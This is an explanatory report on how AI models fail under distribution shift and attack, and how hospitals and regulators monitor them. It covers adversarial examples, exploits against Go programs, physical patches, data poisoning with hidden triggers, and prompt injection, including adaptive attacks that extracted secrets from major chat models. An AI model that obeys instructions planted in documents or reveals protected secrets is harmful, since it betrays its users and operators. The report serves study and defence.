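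**Warnings about known failures.** Wrong advice still misled doctors in the 2025 trial after 20 hours of general training, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether the training helped. More specific warnings look promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested them with 72 doctors who had AI training. Each doctor received six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, plus a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families.

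Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the strongest evidence here for a practical remedy, because the warnings give doctors a reason to doubt particular answers. But the warnings also come from models, and if all three have learned the same outdated guideline, the light could be green for a wrong answer. Training people on a model's known failures has a similar limit, since a new shift can produce failures that nobody has seen.

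Another approach is to divide the work instead of having a person review every answer. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. They caution that this is a correlation, and that the experiments may have differed in other ways.

### Loss of skill

All of these remedies require a person who can still do the task. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people who let AI do their thinking may lose both the skill and the motivation to work without it. They accept that some loss of skill is harmless. People who use calculators get slower at mental arithmetic, for example, but calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. Language models are less reliable and affect broader abilities, including the judgement people need to evaluate the models' answers.

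*Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* reports a small set of trial interviews in which most participants did not fear losing their clinical autonomy, though loss of skill came up as a risk. The paper cites a review that describes loss of skill as a gradual process in which doctors have fewer opportunities to practise diagnosis. These interviews and arguments identify a plausible risk but do not measure its size.

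A hospital might not notice the loss of skill while the model works well. Suppose the doctor in the first example gets out of practice and overrides only 30% of wrong advice instead of 50%, while still overriding 10% of correct advice. Before the shift, this lowers the combined accuracy of doctor and model from 86% to 84%, which would be hard to detect. After the shift, the drop is from 74% to 66%. The hospital could notice the loss earlier by having doctors diagnose some cases without the model and tracking their accuracy. Diagnosing these cases would also give the doctors practice.

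## Opponents who manipulate what the model sees

A fraudster or an enemy army might deliberately confuse a model, unlike a hospital that buys a new scanner. An opponent looks for the inputs on which the model does worst, adapts when the defender responds, and tries to hide any changes to the inputs. In the pneumonia example, randomly chosen markers cut the model's accuracy to 50%. Someone who controlled the markers could cut it to zero by giving every patient the misleading style, and each X-ray would still look normal.

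### Why robustness to noise is not enough

Developers often test image models on fog, blur and sensor noise. These disturbances do not depend on the model, whereas an opponent's do. Suppose a model adds up d pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of +w or −w, and every value moves up or down by ε. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel out. An opponent can choose each direction so that all the effects add up:

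$$\text{typical change from noise}=\varepsilon w\sqrt{d}\qquad\text{change from an opponent}=\varepsilon w d$$

If a model scores an image by taking a weighted sum of its d values, an opponent can move the score √d times as far as typical noise of the same size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. A neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum for very small changes, so it can pass every noise test and still fail on an image that looks unchanged to a person. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

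Rare situations give an opponent a similar advantage. A model's failure in one hardly affects its average accuracy, but an opponent who finds the failure can create that situation every time.

### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on attacked examples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) expresses this as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

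$$\min_{\theta}\;E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here δ is a change to the input, Δ is the set of changes the opponent may make, and θ is the model's weights. The inner step finds the allowed change to each example that most increases the loss, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed examples. Group DRO has the same structure, but its inner step finds the group of examples with the highest loss instead of altering each example.

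Nobody can solve the inner step exactly for a large network, so training approximates it by repeatedly nudging the input in the direction that raises the loss and pulling it back whenever it leaves Δ. Training this way takes several times as much computation and lowers accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each of three image collections. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, or 4 for ImageNet.

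| | Best ordinary model | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The first two columns overstate the accuracy lost through adversarial training, because the best ordinary models also have stronger designs. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, adversarially trained models were on average 8 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 17 on CIFAR-100 and 9 on ImageNet. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024.

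The training protects mainly against the changes in Δ. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), attacks could alter a few pixels by any amount. Altering ten of an image's 1,024 pixels reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to about 0.1%. Networks trained to resist small changes to the whole image did better, but altering 20 pixels still reduced the accuracy of some to about 5% to 15%.

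The last column of the table is also an upper limit, since a stronger attack might succeed where these failed. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) measured one ImageNet network's accuracy at 48.4% under a single standard attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that Bunzel's figures also use. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a retest of more than 50 defended models which found that the original papers had usually overstated robustness by more than ten points. It also cites a test of 16 models against nine types of attack, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing.

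### Certified robustness

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. One approach limits how fast the model's score can change. Suppose a yes-or-no model answers according to the sign of its score f(x), and the score never changes by more than K times the length of the change to the input. (The length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.) The answer is then safe within this radius:

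$$R=\frac{|f(x)|}{K}$$

If the score is 0.6 and K is 1, an opponent has to move the score by 0.6 to flip the answer, which requires changing the input by at least 0.6. This guarantee holds for every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) built networks of this kind with up to two billion weights. Its best model for a radius of 36/255 classified 57.0% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, and its answer was both correct and certified for 41.2%. A version trained for a radius of 1 scored 41.0% and 22.4% on the same two measures.

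These radii are very small. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an opponent could reach a radius of 36/255 by changing a single colour value by 36 brightness levels, or all 150,528 values by less than a tenth of a level each. The attacks on ImageNet models in the table could change every value by four levels, and a change of that size has a length of about 6 on the same scale.

The other leading approach, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the winning answer's share of the vote, the radius is:

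$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ at 0.5, a 90% vote gives a radius of 0.64 and a 99% vote gives 1.16. More noise increases the radius for a given vote, but it also makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers the vote. Because the software estimates p from a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

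The sampling takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), the original method used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, and certifying 50,000 ImageNet images took over 1,500 hours of GPU time. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method that is nearly ten times faster.

A sticker or a forged laboratory result usually changes the input by far more than the certified radius, so the certificate does not cover it. Even within the radius, a certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is correct. If every answer from the marker model at the new hospital were certified, half would still be wrong.

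### Gaps in a superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple way to beat KataGo, the strongest public program for the board game Go. The method works even though Go should favor a defender, since an opponent can make only legal moves and the best programs learn by playing against themselves.

*Adversarial policies in Go* describes an attacking program trained by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. When the researchers blocked this, a new attacker found a different weakness. This attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround them, and then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo doesn't recognise the danger to the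 ring until it is too late.

The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. With ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker loses to amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting this weakness rather than by playing well. KataGo's confidence gave no useful warning, because it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

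Two other superhuman programs shared the weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against one of the retrained versions. But after further training, the attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 steps.

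Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was a later version of KataGo with more of this training. The second was a version of KataGo trained over nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist it. The third was a new Go program based on a vision transformer, a different type of network. The table shows how often a newly trained attacker beat each at 65,536 search steps per move.

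| Defence | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used some form of ring. The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, an attacker that had not taken part in them won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 steps, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The attacker in the table did better, and training it took about a quarter of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

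KataGo's developer gives a likely explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work. Rings rarely arise when the program plays itself, and there are many kinds, which differ in size and in the stones inside them, among other things. The program has too few examples to learn them all, and its skill in ordinary fights does not carry over. Normal opponents almost never create these out-of-distribution positions, so a record of games against such opponents, however long, would not have revealed the problem.

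### Patches, camouflage and decoys

An opponent in the physical world usually can't edit a camera's pixels but can change what is in front of the camera. One method is to wear a patch, a printed pattern designed to mislead a model. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, designed a patch for each of 11 models that find people in images and draw a box around each person. Six were object detectors and five were small vision-language models that could run on a robot or vehicle. Each patch covered the middle of the person but left the head and limbs visible.

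Covering part of a person can by itself make a model miss them, so the researchers counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square the same size as the patch. The table shows how often the patch made one vision-language model, InternVL3-2B, miss the person in photographs like those used to design the patch and in street scenes recorded by Waymo vehicles.

| Result | Familiar scenes | Street scenes |
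|---|---|---|
| No box | 56.7% | 4.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 1.0% | 29.5% |
| Box around the patch | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| All failures | 57.7% | 35.4% |

The patch succeeded less often in the new scenes, but its successes were more dangerous because misplaced boxes rose from 1.0% of images to 30.8%. Software that receives no box can slow the vehicle or alert a person, but it can't tell a misplaced box from a correct one because these models give no confidence score with their boxes.

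Without any patch, the model found only 27.6% of the people on the street, compared with over 90% in the familiar scenes, so the lower total does not mean that it was safer there. The street figures in the table come from the 305 images out of 999 in which it found the person behind the grey square. The patch had also been designed on the familiar scenes, so the change of scene was a distribution shift for the attack as well as for the model.

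The three conventional detectors still failed mostly by drawing no box. Qwen3-VL-2B's failure rate rose from 20.1% to 39.7%, and all of these failures were boxes in the wrong place or around the patch. The patch worked against MiniCPM-V 4.6 on 9.2% of the familiar images with the original request, but on 42.7% when the researchers rephrased it.

Liang and colleagues added the patches digitally and had full access to each model, so a real attacker with a printed patch might be less effective. Shirts that other researchers had designed to fool older detectors had no effect on any of the 11 models. An opponent may therefore need to know roughly which model is in use.

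Camouflage hides a real target, while a decoy makes something worthless look like one. Adversarial training and certificates offer little help against a good decoy, because both assume a small change to a real object. An inflatable tank can look exactly like a real one, so a model that labels it a tank has classified the image correctly. Detecting the decoy requires other evidence, such as heat or movement, which the opponent may also try to fake.

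### Corrupted training data

An opponent who can alter the training data can plant a shortcut, an attack called data poisoning. The model may then behave normally until the planted feature appears and acts as a trigger. The hospital tag that Adebayo and colleagues added to one class of X-rays worked much like such a trigger.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a trigger. A trigger that appears in one of 1,000 test images can change the test score by at most 0.1 percentage points, and it has no effect if it appears in none of them. Heat maps are not a dependable check either, as the experiment with the hospital tag showed.

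In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways list poisoned data, false sensor readings and hidden triggers among the risks to military advisory systems such as Maven, the US targeting system. They cite research in which triggered behaviour survived standard safety measures, including deliberate attempts to provoke it. That research was experimental, and they report no case in a military system.

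### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives the user's request and any retrieved documents as text, so it may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. For example, a company's web page could contain a hidden instruction to recommend the company's product, and the user would see only the recommendation.

Tests with a fixed list of attacks make defences look much stronger than they are. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. In the original tests, almost no attacks were reported to succeed against most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

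An attacker can adapt an attack without access to the model's weights. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker controls only a pop-up and its own web pages, and gets up to ten rounds of feedback from the defended system. Repeated attempts help an attacker even without feedback. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

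The gap between fixed and adapted attacks was still present in 2026. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on Qwen3-4B, a small model. On average, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adapted one 41.8%. Some defences that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks let through up to half of the adapted ones.

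Larger models were also vulnerable. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker tried to extract secrets that the researchers had placed in the models' instructions. With their default safety settings, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all eventually revealed every secret, although the attacker needed longer with Claude. The companies have since released newer models, which may be harder to attack this way.

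### The case for progress

The most encouraging result in that study came from a separate program that checked each answer before the user received it. No secret got through in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A program can easily search an answer for a known secret, but it has no comparable way to detect medical or military advice that a planted document has distorted.

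*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that lasting defences rely on things an opponent cannot easily change, such as where a document came from. A hospital could let its assistant take dosing rules only from a database that outsiders cannot edit. This would prevent a web page from supplying a false rule, though it would not catch an outdated one in the database.

In Go, Tseng and colleagues found that resisting any one fixed attack took less computing power than finding it. Over the nine rounds, the search for attacks used 18 times as much computing power as the defence. Finding varied attacks with less computing power might therefore let a program train against enough of them to remove most of its weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while an opponent is still learning to exploit it.

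Image models have also improved. Bunzel found that the average accuracy of adversarially trained ImageNet models on unaltered images rose from 62.6% for models published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. Hu and colleagues raised the share of ImageNet images with a correct answer certified at a radius of 1 to 22.4%, from 14.2% for an earlier model of the same general type. Their results were still improving as they widened the networks, so larger models may raise that share further.

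## Monitoring, updating and limits on use

Conditions keep changing after a model goes into use, even if nobody is trying to fool it, so somebody has to check that it still works. The obvious check is to compare its predictions with actual outcomes, but those can take weeks to arrive.

### Late outcomes

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The table compares the systems' performance before launch and after the first six months of use.

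| What the model predicts | Outcome known after | AUROC, before and after | Calibration slope, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatients | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.85 |
| Poor outcome after a scan | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 means that differences in predicted risk match differences in actual risk. With a slope of 0.71, if the model gives one patient ten times the odds of another, the first patient's actual odds are only about five times as high.

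In the first six months, the AUROCs of the intensive care and sepsis models fell by only 0.01, but their calibration slopes dropped to 0.88 and 0.86. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have noticed the problem late. The scan model's AUROC fell more, by 0.03, in the same period.

Hospitals can monitor some warning signs without outcome data. The slopes fell when the model ran with more empty input fields, for example because a laboratory result was still pending. Late data was associated with lower slopes in three of the four systems. Changes in patient demographics had a much weaker association. These are correlations from one organisation, so they don't prove that missing data caused the decline. But a hospital can count empty fields the same day, so this is an easy first check.

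### A shift test, step by step

A hospital can use a shift test to look for changes in the values of filled fields, which a count of empty fields would miss. The test checks whether recent cases as a group come from the same distribution as older ones. It can pick up a change that is visible only across many cases, unlike detectors for unfamiliar inputs, which check one case at a time.

The first step is to choose what to compare. A patient's record may have dozens of fields, and comparing them all takes a lot of data, so many tests compare the model's outputs instead. In the pneumonia example, the model that relies on the marker gives only four different probabilities.

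| Predicted chance of pneumonia | Share of patients, training hospital | Share of patients, new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 98.7% | 38.5% | 25% |
| 82.6% | 11.5% | 25% |
| 17.4% | 11.5% | 25% |
| 1.3% | 38.5% | 25% |

The second step is to measure how far apart the two groups are. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2=E[k(u,u')]+E[k(v,v')]-2\,E[k(u,v)]$$

Here u and u′ are the outputs for two random older cases, v and v′ are the outputs for two random recent ones, and k is a measure of similarity. If older cases resemble each other more than they resemble recent ones, the result is positive. In the simplest version, k is 1 when two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. For the two hospitals, this gives 0.323 + 0.250 − 2 × 0.250 = 0.073.

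The third step tests whether chance could explain the difference. The software pools all the cases, shuffles them into two random groups and recalculates the distance, then repeats the process many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

To monitor a model in use, a hospital repeats the test on a rolling window, such as the last 14 days. If it tests every day and raises an alarm when p is below 0.05, it should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes, or about four with a threshold of 0.01. These false alarms tend to cluster because each 14-day window shares 13 days with the next.

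The marker model would fail this test at the new hospital within days, although a detector that checked its two features one patient at a time would find nothing unusual. But a shift test cannot detect every failure, and some kinds of concept shift can be detected only from outcomes. Suppose a new drug halves the risk of death for patients with a certain condition without changing any of their measurements at admission. The model's inputs and outputs stay the same, so the test finds nothing, but the predicted risks for these patients are now twice as high as they should be.

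### Shift tests at seven Toronto hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried this approach on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Their model used 91 features, including laboratory tests and imaging reports, to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They compared several shift tests on artificial shifts, and MMD on the model's outputs performed best. They then ran this test over a 14-day rolling window, chosen partly because the average stay was just under two weeks.

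In February 2015, two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, but the researchers detected no shift. At another hospital, they detected shifts when the number of BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) changed. With these shifts, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The BNP shift also lowered the AUROC for diseases of the nervous system by 0.26.

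A new test mattered less than a change in how often doctors ordered old ones, possibly because an order is itself informative. A doctor who requests a D-dimer test usually suspects a clot, so if the hospital changes its ordering policy, the presence of a result no longer means the same thing. A maintenance log that recorded only new equipment would not include such a policy change.

The length of the window matters because a long average can hide a short disruption. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier years, but the rolling window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

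The study simulated monitoring on old records, so it doesn't show how staff would respond to the alarms. The researchers also needed the patients' outcomes to tell which shifts had done harm, and a hospital would not have those outcomes when the alarm went off.

### Harmful and harmless shift

A shift is harmful only if it makes the model's advice worse. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil et al., 2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, near Toronto, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A shift test on the images and the model's outputs detected the first wave, with some delay, but the model's average AUROC for the 14 conditions it was trained to find hardly changed.

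An average score can hide harm to some patients. When Kore and colleagues simulated a change in the share of patients from each hospital site, average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual conditions changed more. Hospitals should therefore check performance separately for each condition that matters.

The p-value is a poor guide to harm because it depends heavily on the number of cases. When the researchers raised the share of male patients in samples of 500 images, p never fell below 0.1. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 once the increase reached 40%. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. With enough data, as at a very large hospital, the test will flag differences too small to affect anyone.

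Kore and colleagues suggest labelling recent cases and measuring performance again when an alarm goes off. Smaller drops in performance take more labels to detect. Thirty labelled X-rays would be plenty to detect the marker model's drop in accuracy from 95% to 50%, but reliably detecting a drop from 95% to 93% would take about 1,000.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated monitoring two commercial chest X-ray AI products at two NHS trusts in Britain. For each type of finding, they kept a running total that rose when the AI reported the finding and fell when it did not, by amounts that depended on the patient's age and sex. For a patient with a 10% chance of a positive result, for example, a positive would add 0.60 and a negative would subtract 0.10. The total drifts upwards if the AI starts to report the finding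 much more often than expected.

They also recorded how often readers accepted the AI's findings over ten sessions in three months. Acceptance was stable at one trust and rose at the other, which Luis and colleagues interpret as a sign of growing automation bias. But the readers may simply have learned that the AI was usually right. Including some cases in which the AI was known to be wrong would help to separate the two explanations. (Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring software.)

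### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy in new conditions from its outputs alone. One subtracts any fall in average confidence from the model's accuracy on old labelled cases. Another sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the model's accuracy on them, then uses the share of new cases above it as the estimate. A third relies on how often different models agree.

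In the pneumonia example, the marker model's average confidence is 95% at the training hospital and 91% at the new one. The first method would therefore estimate its accuracy there at 91%, when it is 50%. The agreement method would be no more accurate if the other models had learned the same shortcut.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 models on 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, it compared each method's ranking of the models with their ranking by actual accuracy. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The table shows four of the methods.

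| Method | Photographs with added distortions | Tissue samples from a new hospital | Chest X-rays, worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in average confidence | 0.88 | −0.51 | −0.75 |
| Share above a confidence threshold | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Agreement between models | 0.99 | −0.64 | −0.53 |
| Separation of classes in the model's features | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Yu and colleagues call a method effective on a dataset if the correlation is above 0.7. Nine of the ten methods were effective on the distorted photographs, but at most one was effective on each of the three datasets built around strong spurious correlations, including the chest X-rays. The last method in the table was effective on one of those three datasets, but it scored below 0.7 on the other two and −0.85 on a collection of online comments. A hospital could not know in advance whether it would work.

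The failures probably come from misplaced confidence. In one dataset of faces, nearly all the blond people in the training images are women, so models tend to be sure that blond men are not blond. The size of the shift seems to matter less. Nine methods were effective on a dataset with very different image backgrounds, where the relation between image and label was fairly stable. Yu and colleagues also found that the methods did much better on groups of images with no strong spurious correlation.

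A method could rank every model correctly and still overestimate the accuracy of all of them, so a good ranking may not be enough for a hospital that has one model and needs to know how accurate it is. These estimates may help to compare models when images get blurrier or noisier. But a hospital most needs a warning when its model might have learned a shortcut, and in that case the estimates are no substitute for labels.

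### What retraining can break

Once labelled cases confirm that a model has got worse, its developers can retrain it on recent data. In the Toronto study, retraining after a shift alarm worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. Subasri and colleagues report that during the pandemic the updated model's AUROC was 0.44 higher than an unchanged model's. This is hard to believe because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less. Elsewhere in the study, the model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses. The study therefore provides some evidence that updating helps, but does not reliably show how much.

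Retraining can also make a model worse at cases it used to handle. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) gives the example of an imaging model that no longer recognises rare tumours after an update. If the recent images contain few such tumours, the usual test score will barely change. Developers can check for this by testing each new version on an archive of old and rare cases. Updates can also improve performance at one site while lowering it at another. In Toronto, performance at academic hospitals fell steadily as a model was fine-tuned on more data from community hospitals.

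Updating a model is harder when its advice changes the outcomes it later learns from. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 30% risk of deteriorating, and the model raises an alarm for anyone above 20%. Doctors treat all of them early, which halves the risk, so 150 deteriorate instead of 300. The hospital then retrains the model on these records.

| | Predicted risk | Alarm? | Patients who deteriorate |
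|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | Yes | 150 |
| Retrained model | 15% | No | 300 |

The retrained model correctly estimates that such patients deteriorate 15% of the time, but the rate is that low only because the alarms prompt early treatment. When the alarms stop, the early treatment stops too. If the hospital retrains the model again, the predicted risk returns to 30% and the cycle repeats.

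The feedback loop can also have the opposite effect. If alarms lead doctors to test more, and so to record more sepsis, in patients the model already rates as high-risk, the new data will seem to confirm the model's predictions.

The same effect complicates monitoring. In this example, the original model predicts 30% and the hospital observes 15%, so the model looks badly calibrated because acting on its predictions lowered the risk. Something similar may have contributed to Kopanitsa's results. The two systems whose calibration worsened most were the ones that prompted staff to act quickly, and they had come to overestimate risk.

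When alarms lead to treatment that changes patients' outcomes, a hospital has to estimate what would have happened without the alarms. It could hide the scores for a random share of patients, but that is hard to justify if the alarms save lives. It could instead record who received treatment because of an alarm and adjust for the treatment's effect, but it would need other evidence to know that effect.

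An update can also change what a score means, as fine-tuning did with the Epic sepsis model, so each new version needs its threshold checked again.

### Operating domains and stop rules

Sometimes the safest response to a shift is to use the model less. An operating domain is a written statement of the conditions in which a system has been shown to work, such as with adult patients, on certain scanners and in certain kinds of ward. The EU's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) expects evidence that an AI system performs safely within its "declared operational domain". It also suggests that authorities ask developers what the system should not be used for.

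Software can enforce some of these limits, for example by rejecting X-rays of children or images from an unlisted scanner. But a domain contains only the conditions that somebody thought to list. The limits would keep the marker model from being used at the new hospital only if its developers had specified the style of marker, and if they had known that the style mattered, they would probably have fixed the model.

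Local validation, such as a silent trial, can reveal limits that nobody anticipated. Subasri and colleagues found that models trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but not the other way round.

A stop rule specifies in advance what will make the hospital investigate, correct or switch off a model. Al-Horani and Tadesse propose a review if AUROC falls by more than 5%, the calibration slope is off by more than 20%, or the Brier score rises by more than 15%. They also use the population stability index (PSI), a measure of how much a distribution has changed:

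$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here p and q are the old and new shares of cases in each category i. The suggested thresholds for the population stability index (PSI) are 0.1 for investigating and 0.2 for retraining. For the marker model's four outputs, the PSI between the two hospitals is 0.33.

Nobody has tested these proposed limits as a set, but Kopanitsa's figures suggest how two of them would work. If the percentages are relative changes, the AUROC rule would eventually have flagged the sepsis and scan models, and the calibration rule would have flagged the sepsis and intensive care models. Neither rule would have flagged any of the four models in the first six months. So a hospital needs both rules, and perhaps stricter ones. Retraining automatically when the PSI is high seems unwise, because the shift could be as harmless as the one Kore and colleagues found.

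A stop rule is useful only if staff can manage without the model. They need a procedure for when it is switched off, and enough practice to follow it. They also need a record of each version, its threshold, the patients used to test it and every later change. Without this record, nobody could quickly tell whether a sudden rise in alarms came from sicker patients or a software update.

### Legal duties in late 2026

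The EU's AI Act makes several of these practices mandatory for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 13, the provider must give users instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it, including by overriding or stopping it and by staying aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It also covers poisoned training data, adversarial examples, and feedback loops in systems that keep learning.

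EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the Act as in force, but these three articles do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit assessment and hiring. For AI in products that already need safety approval, the date is 2 August 2028. The National Law Review puts medical devices in this second group. (The Act exempts purely military systems, and the US military has its own policy on them.)

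These rules will cover a system put on the market before the start date for its category only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. The exemption for older systems gives companies a reason to leave old models unchanged, even though all four unchanged models that Kopanitsa followed got worse. Retraining might count as a significant change, so companies that maintain their models could face more duties than those that don't.

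The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The Omnibus dropped a planned compulsory template for this monitoring. Instead, the European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

US regulators have tried to make updates easier. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), whose current version dates from August 2025, lets the maker of an AI medical device agree changes with the agency in advance. The plan describes the changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance also covers when a change still needs a new submission.

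A plan for the pneumonia model might allow yearly retraining on X-rays from the same types of scanner if each version passes a fixed test. This suits gradual shifts that the maker can foresee. Al-Horani and Tadesse argue that such plans work less well for unpredictable shifts. The plan is unlikely to cover a pandemic, for example.

Aviation rules for AI are still drafts. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, based on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In June 2026, it published a proposed third issue of its technical guidance, which covers the monitoring of systems in use. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Digital Omnibus added a paragraph to seven articles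 of the EU's civil aviation law, so the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules for AI safety components under those articles.

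## The Minab school strike and military targeting advice

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main advisory system for air strikes. US forces were using it on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. That day, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh, a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, during morning lessons. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base, and a US database still listed the building as a military target.

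### What the Maven Smart System does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon attempt to use computer vision on drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds, grew out of it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes software that combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024, US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

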